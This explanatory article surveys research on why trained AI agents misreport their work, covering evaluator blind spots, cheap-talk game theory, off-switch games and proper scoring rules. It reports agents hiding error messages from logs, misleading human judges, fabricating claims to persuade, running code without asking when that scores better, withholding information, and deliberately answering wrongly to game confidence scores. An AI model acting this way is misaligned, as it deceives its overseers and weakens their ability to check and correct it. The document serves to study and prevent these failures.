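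Harris and colleagues also tested a partial remedy in which they told the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. In one small experiment, a model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly, and it could earn reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Some models also saw a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. When these models were later given a label describing an evaluator who could not be swayed, their rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. The results varied widely, and three of the nine labelled runs never lost the original model's habit of agreeing. The method also requires developers to know their evaluator's weaknesses well enough to describe them.

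Both theorems concern training that judges an agent only by its behaviour, so they do not rule out methods that try to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. There is also evidence that capable models often state their beliefs when asked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses, then measured how well a single stated probability could replace the inferred belief. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but did significantly worse for weak ones. This suggests that the best models' stated beliefs are largely consistent with their other responses, but a model that always gave the evaluator's opinion could be just as consistent.

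### When the agent changes the evidence

A coding agent can often change what its evaluator sees, for instance by choosing what to log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns from their preferences. The paper assumes that these people see only part of what happens and estimate the rest, whereas earlier theoretical work assumed that they see everything. Training then favours the behaviour that the evaluators estimate to be most valuable, which may not be the behaviour that is actually most valuable.

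Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its work look better by causing the evaluator to overestimate it more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value that the best behaviour would achieve, to stop the evaluator from underestimating its work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan what to do next. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, and the best-looking behaviour is not the best behaviour, then the best-looking behaviour involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

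In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The evaluator sees only a log file, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation does not appear in it. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

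A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability p of a hidden failure, they value this log at 1 − p(5 + r). They value a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

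If r is 1, the optimiser benefits from hiding failures unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals one. The table shows the actual and apparent value of three policies when r is 1. The trusting evaluator thinks p is 50%, and the installation works half the time. The suspicious evaluator thinks p is 90%, and the installation works 10% of the time.

| Policy | Actual value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Actual value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
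|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the trusting evaluator, training leads to deceptive inflation, because it selects the policy of hiding errors, which appears to be worth 1.5 points more than it is. With the suspicious evaluator, training leads to overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would take the quiet log as a sign of concealment, so training instead selects an installation that will probably fail but whose failures are visible. Lang and colleagues got both results in simulated training runs with these numbers.

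Suspicion therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the installation works more than a third of the time, a sufficiently suspicious evaluator makes training select the best policy, which is to log any errors. If it works less often than that, but still sometimes, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and no level of suspicion makes training select it.

An agent can also get credit for work it has not done by staying silent. In a second example, successfully installing NumPy, another software package, leaves no message in the log by default. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with no message means success, training selects an agent that skips the installation. If the evaluator is 10% sure, training selects an agent that produces a long log the evaluator would rather not read.

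The gap between apparent and actual value would disappear on average if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, since they would then discount the lack of error messages in the logs of an agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They tried a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can see, and it found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the agent still hid errors. There, a successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices could not show how they valued each of the two outcomes.

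The analysis assumes that people estimate the expected value of everything the agent might have done, which is unrealistic in complex settings. It also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator directly, so it covers tampering with a log but not a false final message.

### Experiments on convincing an evaluator

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training on human feedback makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about a long text. They found that training increased the rate at which people accepted wrong work by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs, without making the models more accurate.

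In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined this study's code and found serious problems with the training on texts. The reward model that scored the answers never received the text, and the model being trained received an extract too short to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. Training could therefore reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being correct. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not had the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids that this reward model lacked.

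They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and changed the instructions. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information explains why the models did not become more accurate, but may not fully explain why they became more misleading. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the setups and did not repeat the human study, so the size of the effect on people remains uncertain. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Their results also show how easily developers can accidentally hide relevant facts from an evaluator.

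Sometimes the evaluator cannot see the relevant facts because they lie in the future. In a human study in *RLHS* (2025), people used models in a simulated marketplace and rated their satisfaction. A model trained on immediate feedback averaged 3.74 at first, but its score fell to 2.65 once people learned the outcome. A model trained on feedback given after a simulation of the outcome averaged 3.71 once people saw the real results. Delaying the score or simulating the outcome can therefore give the evaluator some of the missing information.

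*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme reward that depended only on how far a model shifted a receiver's belief. On test cases named after the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, the model facing a stubborn receiver invented about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. Models trained against stubborn receivers used false information at a rate of nearly 1.0, compared with 0.73 for those trained against neutral receivers. Making an evaluator harder to convince can therefore increase fabrication if the reward depends only on convincing them.

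The form of a report also affects how well people can judge it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, half of which were wrong. It measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when people saw an explanation that only supported the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. A developer could ask an agent to include the case against its own result, although an agent rewarded for approval has a reason to make that case weak.

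### Check for the gap

You can find out what an evaluator cannot see by listing the claims the agent makes in its reports and, next to each one, what the evaluator has available when scoring it. For the claim "all tests pass", a program that reruns the tests has the results, while a developer who reads only the closing message has only the agent's word. The next question is whether someone with only this material could tell a true claim from a false one. If they couldn't, the reward for that claim can depend only on how convincing it sounds. Chandna and colleagues made this check by giving another language model both the full and the shortened texts and asking whether the shortened ones contained enough information to answer the questions.

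The next step is to check whether the evaluator's mistakes are predictable. You can take a sample of reports the evaluator has already scored and establish the truth by a slower method, such as having an expert examine the complete records or waiting for the outcome. Then you can sort the mistakes by features the agent could notice, such as the programming language or the difficulty of the task. If the mistakes cluster, an agent could learn to exploit them. This check can only find mistakes that the slower method reveals, and it covers only the kinds of task in the sample.

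Difficulty is a good feature to start with. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studied mathematical answers that an automatic checker had approved. Human experts re-examined them and found that the share of wrong answers rose from 28% to 35% to 49% as the model needed more attempts. This can happen even if the checker is equally strict with every problem. Suppose it approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, about 49% are. Language models that judged the same answers underestimated how many were wrong, so they are a poor substitute for human re-examination.

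The final check is how far the agent controls what the evaluator sees. It starts with a list of everything the agent can write, delete or leave out, including logs, test files and its closing message. The evaluator then scores the same work twice, once from the agent's version of the evidence and once from a complete record the agent could not alter. If the agent's version scores higher on average, training on those scores rewards deceptive inflation. If good work scores lower on the agent's version, the agent has a reason to spend effort proving what it did, even when that effort would be better spent on the task.

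## Measure the conflict of interest when nothing can be checked

Sometimes an evaluator cannot check a report. For example, a developer may have to plan the coming week around an agent's estimate of how much of a job it has finished, with no tests to run or log to read. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and nobody can check them. The developer can still learn something from cheap talk if the agent's goals are roughly the same as the developer's, and we can use game theory to calculate how much.

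The coding agent that earns 10 for "done" and 2 for "failed" says "done" whether or not its program works, so we learn nothing from its report. We have a better chance of learning something when the response an agent wants depends on the facts.

### An agent that wants a slightly high estimate

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In a simple version of the model, the fact is a number ω that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose ω is the share of the job that the agent has finished, and a is the share that the developer assumes when making plans. Their payoffs are

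Developer: −(a − ω)²

Agent: −(a − ω − b)²

The developer wants an accurate estimate, but the agent wants one that is too high by b, its bias. For example, a slightly optimistic developer might give the agent more computing time, while a wildly optimistic one would set a deadline that the agent misses.

Suppose b is 0.04 and the agent has finished half the job. If the developer believed any figure the agent gave, the agent would say 54%. A developer who expected this would subtract 4 points, so the agent would then do best to say 58%. Each correction gives the agent a reason to exaggerate further, so no stable arrangement lets the developer work out the exact figure from the report.

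A vaguer report can be stable. Suppose the agent says only which of several intervals ω lies in, and the developer assumes ω is at the midpoint of that interval. To exaggerate, the agent would have to claim the next interval up, which might raise the developer's estimate by far more than the agent wants. The arrangement is stable if the agent is indifferent between claiming two neighbouring intervals when ω is on the border between them. When ω is on either side of the border, the agent then prefers to claim the interval that contains it.

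This condition determines how long the intervals are. Let t be a border, with an interval of length ℓⱼ below it and one of length ℓⱼ₊₁ above it. The midpoints are t − ℓⱼ/2 and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2. An agent at the border wants an estimate of t + b, so it is indifferent only if t + b is halfway between the midpoints:

t + b = t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4

Rearranging gives the rule for the lengths:

ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If N intervals fill the whole range from 0 to 1, the shortest has length

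ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This length must be positive, so the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

When b is 0.04, the left side of this inequality is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so there can be at most four intervals. Their lengths are 1, 17, 33 and 49 percentage points, and the borders between them are at 1%, 18% and 51%. The developer's four possible estimates are 0.5%, 9.5%, 34.5% and 75.5%.

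An agent that has finished 40% of the job wants the developer to assume 44%. If it honestly names the third interval, the developer assumes 34.5%, which is 9.5 points below the agent's target. If it claims the fourth, the developer assumes 75.5%, which is 31.5 points above it. The agent therefore tells the truth, although nobody can check its report and it gets no reward for honesty.

### How much truth survives

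Sobel and Crawford prove that the sender's reports take this form in every equilibrium of their model. They also prove that the best equilibrium gives the receiver more information as the two sides' preferences become more similar. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of b. The developer's typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Agent's bias b | Largest number of intervals | Developer's typical error |
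|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact figures possible | 0 points |
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 points |
| 0.04 | 4 | 11 points |
| 0.08 | 3 | 16 points |
| 0.12 | 2 | 19 points |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (reports carry no information) | 29 points |

A report can still convey some of the truth when the conflict of interest is small, but it conveys less as the conflict grows. Even with a bias of 1 point, the report can convey only which of seven intervals contains the figure, rather than the exact figure.

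The intervals get longer towards the top, so reports of low progress are more precise than reports of high progress. With a bias of 0.04, a report that the agent has barely started places its progress within one percentage point, while a report in the top interval could mean anything from 51% to 100%.

The same rule affects the design of a progress form. Suppose the form offers four equal categories, and the developer assumes the midpoint of whichever one the agent ticks. An agent with a bias of 0.04 that has finished 24% of its task wants the developer to assume 28%. Ticking the first category, which is the honest answer, gives an estimate of 12.5%, while ticking the second gives 37.5%. The second estimate is closer to 28%, so the agent exaggerates. It would have no reason to exaggerate if the boundaries between categories were at 1%, 18% and 51%.

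It is easier to get a truthful report of a fact when its possible values are far apart. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bias b is 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the receiver's action is then 1/16 away from what the sender wants instead of 3/16. If the bias is below 1/8, claiming the next state up would move the action further from what the sender wants than the truth would, so the sender reports the exact state. A developer may therefore get a truthful answer about which of four stages a job has reached from an agent that would misreport a percentage slightly.

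Asking for longer or more detailed reports does not raise the limit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes this point about artificial agents that can send each other messages. If their rewards partly conflict, the conflict determines how fine-grained their communication can be in equilibrium, however much the channel can carry.

The two sides may also communicate less than the limit allows. An equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. In the one with a single interval, the agent's messages are meaningless and the developer ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. On average, both do better with more intervals, since the agent's expected loss in any of these equilibria is the developer's plus b².

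Wolitzky describes one reason to expect the most informative equilibrium, based on the test that a sender in the lowest possible state should do at least as well as if it could prove its state. Suppose b is 0.04 and the agent has done none of the job, so it wants an estimate of 4%. With three intervals, the developer would estimate 8.7%, and the agent would rather prove that the figure is zero. With four intervals, the developer would estimate 0.5%, which the agent prefers to zero. Only the four-interval equilibrium passes the test.

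Even an agent that wants the same response in every state may answer a comparison honestly. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods cares only about making a sale, and the buyer will buy at most one. The seller can truthfully say which good is better, since it gains nothing from steering the buyer to the worse one. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer could similarly ask an agent which of two drafts is better instead of whether a draft is good. But the seller is honest only because it is indifferent between the goods, and a slightly higher commission on one could decide its answer.

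### Estimate the bias

Applying the model to a real agent requires a sample of states and two responses for each: the one that would earn the agent the most, and the one the evaluator would choose if they knew the facts. The bias is the difference between them. If it is small and roughly constant, the formula gives the number of grades of report the evaluator can hope to distinguish. If the agent's preferred response is the same in every state, the evaluator should treat its reports about a single quantity as uninformative and look for a way to check them.

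The result is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that every state is equally likely, that losses grow with the square of the error, and that both sides know the bias. A developer who underestimates the bias will trust a high figure too much.

### Senders that learn by trial and error

The model also assumes that both sides have reached an equilibrium, which a learning system may not do. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple reinforcement learning programs play the game for up to ten million rounds. One learned which message to send in each state, and the other learned how to respond to each message. The programs converged to equilibrium play, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the programs reached either the most or the second most informative equilibrium. Human subjects in laboratory versions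 of the game tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, got a different result by changing the receiver. Their sender also learns from reward, but the receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it optimally. They prove that a biased sender never settles on any equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, unless the bias is too small to matter on their grid of states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same messages for all the highest states. In each lower state, it learned to send the message that belonged to a higher one. The lowest message gradually fell out of use, the sender found a new use for it, and the cycle began again.

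These shifting messages were more informative than those in the best equilibrium, and both sides did better. A learning sender can therefore reveal more than the theoretical limit. But this result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change in what the messages mean. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would be worse if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender, as a developer reading an agent's reports might.

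### Language models that know their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave eight language models the role of sender. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. A statistical program played the receiver and learned how each model's messages corresponded to the states. The study made 39,569 calls to the models, including those for some later variations.

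The researchers scored how much the messages revealed about the state, from 0 if they were unrelated to it to 1 if they identified it. The table shows the average score for seven of the eight models alongside the score for the most informative equilibrium. The researchers excluded the eighth model, Llama-3.3-70B, because it often didn't follow the required format.

| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
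|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 and a true state of 0.50 a model would report 0.62. They did not use intervals, and telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

These messages were informative but not truthful. A receiver who knows the sender's habit of exaggerating can subtract the bias and recover the exact state. The benchmark's statistical receiver learned to do this, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. A human reader who took the number at face value would have been misled every time, ending up with exactly the estimate the sender wanted.

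Vagueness did not increase the sender's payoff in this experiment, so the results do not refute the argument that an optimiser misreports when doing so increases its payoff. The receiver learned from a model's own messages, so it could undo any consistent exaggeration. With a bias of 0.04, a sender whose messages reveal the state loses 0.0016 on average, while one that uses the four equilibrium intervals loses 0.0148. A perfect payoff maximiser choosing one policy for the whole experiment would therefore also have revealed the state.

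A lack of ability also doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, they named a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The hint usually increased the sender's own loss. It is unclear how many of the reasoning models calculated the intervals rather than recalling a standard formula. When the prompt included an impossible number of intervals instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium, in 9–35% of its messages.

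The benchmark does show that describing a payoff in a prompt is not enough to make a model behave like the sender in the theory. The models had not been trained on this payoff, and nothing in the experiment shows that they were trying to maximise it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness were rewarded. Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded test this more directly.

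### An agent that wants what the human wants

If the bias b is zero, the agent and the developer want the same estimate, and an exact, honest figure is best for both. A learning agent may still fail to learn to report it. When Calvano and colleagues removed the bias, their sender achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full communication, but never all of it in the main simulations. While learning, the sender sometimes sent random messages, so the receiver treated extreme messages with caution, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate. When the sender reduced its random experimentation very slowly, it nearly always learned to report the exact state.

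Shared goals also matter for shutdown. The argument that an agent will deceive its overseer to avoid correction assumes that the agent has a fixed objective and counts shutdown as a loss. The off-switch game, a 2017 model, replaces this agent with one that wants to maximise the human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is. The agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

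Suppose a coding agent could delete some old files. It estimates a 60% chance that deleting them would benefit the developer by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. The developer knows which outcome would occur.

- Deleting the files at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the developer will stop the deletion if it would do harm.

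The agent therefore waits. It prefers waiting only because it is uncertain whether the deletion is beneficial. If it were certain that the deletion was beneficial, waiting and acting would both be worth 10. The agent also has a reason to describe the proposed deletion accurately, since a misinformed developer might make the wrong decision.

This depends on the developer's judgement. If they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still more than the 2 that acting is worth. If they are wrong 40% of the time, waiting is also worth 2. Above 40%, the agent does better by deleting the files without asking.

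### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may avoid oversight even when it has exactly the same goal as a perfectly rational human.

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files using code that the agent has obtained. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what both sides get if the code runs. If it does not run, both get 0.

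| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. A human with version 1.0 expects an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff across all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent and the human can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer that a request means modern code, and so refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, and it requires the agent to bypass the human whenever it has legacy code.

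If the agent could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could allow only the combinations worth 3 and 5. The average would rise to 2, and the agent could always wait for permission. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, no policy does better than always deferring to the human.

Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks. If the human knows the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the agent now runs one type of code without asking. Letting the agent send a few more messages can also make it defer less often, if the messages are still too few to describe everything it has seen. A developer who improves either payoffs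 or deference may therefore harm the other.

### When a helpful agent hides information

A shared goal can remove a reason to hide failures. In the example from Lang and colleagues, training on human feedback favoured an agent that hid error messages. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which the agent installing CUDA shares the human's goal. The installation succeeds half the time, and logging is off by default. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and gets 0. If the agent turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked. This is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent's best policy is to reveal its errors.

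In other cases, the best policy is to hide something. Emmons and colleagues say that an agent interferes with observations if its action gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have. They identify three reasons an agent that shares the human's goal might do so.

One reason is that the agent knows something it cannot state directly. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the agent knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. If the agent can communicate only by removing items from the list, it should remove the incompatible versions so that any version the human picks will work. The shorter list contains fewer facts about what is available, but a human who knows the agent's policy can learn from it which versions are compatible.

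An agent that wants only what the human wants may also give a false report to find out what the human prefers. In another example, a human is choosing between two computers that are both built around ordinary processors. The agent makes one appear to be built around graphics processors, so that the human's choice will show which type they prefer. The agent can then use this knowledge when it makes later choices for them.

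The third reason is that the human might make better decisions with less information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show the human the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better setting but not the values. A human who reads the summary knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

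Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two options seem close in value. In their model, a human facing options worth x and 0 picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where a higher β means a more reliable human. The results for β = 1 are:

- With the summary, the human always sees a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time, which is worth 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 on average.
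- With the manual, the human chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7. The average is (0.73 + 6.99)/2 = 3.86.

The agent should therefore show the summary. The advantage is small and depends on how reliable the human is. If β is 0.1, so that the human chooses almost at random, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39. An agent that misjudges the human's reliability could withhold the manual from someone who would have done better with it.

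Better communication removes some of these reasons. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agent can freely tell the human everything it knows, it never needs to hide observations to pass on what it knows. It also doesn't need to disguise a choice if the human can tell it their preferences. In practice, reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them. Communicating freely also doesn't remove the incentive to simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes, because that incentive can arise even when both sides know the same things.

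A shared goal therefore gives an agent a reason to tell the human whatever will improve the result, but not to disclose everything. A developer who wants a complete record for its own sake has to require one, for instance by having the agent attach the full log to every summary.

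## Score forecasts when the outcome will be known

A developer who cannot check a report when it is made may be able to score it later, once the outcome is known. Suppose a coding agent finishes a program on Monday and the developer will run it on a customer's data on Tuesday. The developer can ask on Monday for the probability that the program will work, then score the answer on Tuesday with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its real belief. Because the score depends on the outcome as well as the report, it can make honesty strictly best for an agent that cares only about its score.

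### How the quadratic rule works

Let r be the probability that the agent reports, and let y be 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, charges the agent a loss of (r − y)². If the agent believes that the program will work with probability p, its expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The agent therefore minimises its loss by reporting exactly what it believes.

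Suppose the agent believes the program will work with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1, it loses nothing when the program works and 1 when it fails, so its expected loss is 0.30.

Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the developer gives the agent a reward of r when the program works and nothing otherwise, the agent expects 0.7r and does best to report 1. If the developer also gives a reward of 1 − r when the program fails, the agent expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, and its best report is still 1.

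The second term of the quadratic loss, p(1 − p), measures the agent's own uncertainty. The agent cannot reduce this term by lying, but it can by finding out more, so the rule also rewards investigation. For example, if a test would show for certain whether the program works, running it before reporting cuts the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.

The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many proper rules. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that describes them all. Take any convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. If the agent believes p and reports r, its expected score is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at r:

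S(r, p) = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)

A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so S(r, p) never exceeds G(p), which is the score for reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report scores less. The quadratic rule comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). At 0.7 this curve has height −0.21, while its tangent at 1 has height −0.30. Another choice of G gives the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

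### Give credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models ask for an answer, not a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual grading rewards guessing, because it gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that under such grading "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

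In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, which always scores zero. By the definition of honesty used so far, such a guess is honest if the model considers no other date more likely, but it still misleads a reader who takes it for knowledge.

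Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that thinks its answer is right with probability q then expects to earn, by answering,

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, q, is above the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 when t is 0.9. A model with 80% confidence should answer at a threshold of 0.75, where its expected score is 0.2, and abstain at a threshold of 0.9, where the expected score for answering is -1.

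Some national exams have used similar deductions. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt them, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing. They also want each question to state its threshold. Otherwise, an undisclosed penalty could determine whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that often guesses.

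Grading is only one source of false answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, shows that learning to predict text already produces errors about facts that lack repeated support in the training data. A better grading rule can stop rewarding guesses about such facts, but it cannot supply the missing information.

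The threshold penalty is closely related to the quadratic rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding up the threshold rewards produces a proper score. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and the grader treats this as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If the grader gives each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), the totals are

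Right answer: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

Wrong answer: −c²

This is 1 point for being right, minus the quadratic loss on the stated confidence.

### What training on these scores has achieved

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on this combined reward and compared it with a model trained only to be correct. Their main measure was calibration error, for which they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence and the share of answers that were right. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several passages of text, and the researchers sometimes removed the relevant passages.

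| Questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind as in training | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, same models | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, separately trained models | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The combined reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the reward mattered more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. That prompt reduced the correctness-trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

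On unfamiliar kinds of question, though, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated. The trained model did better than that, but given one right and one wrong answer, it assigned higher confidence to the right one only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

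The point for being right is essential. Suppose a developer scores only the stated confidence, and a model is 60% sure of its best answer. If the model gives that answer and reports 60% confidence, it loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and honestly reports 0% confidence, it loses nothing, even though the answer is useless.

Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this. When they trained a small model on the quadratic or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets. They also tried a reward that gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted twice the quadratic loss. An attempt with an honestly reported confidence of p then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. On their modified HotpotQA questions, the model trained this way was right on 53% of the easiest questions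 and 10% of the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% for a model trained only to be correct. In some runs the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With the ordinary quadratic loss, an honest attempt earns p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative, and accuracy stayed at 63% and 20%. A proper score that weights every threshold equally also gives no reason to fail on purpose, but accuracy on the easier problems of one mathematics dataset was lower under this score (33%) than under the correctness reward (53%).

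Other researchers train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. A fixed reward of this kind sets a single level of caution.

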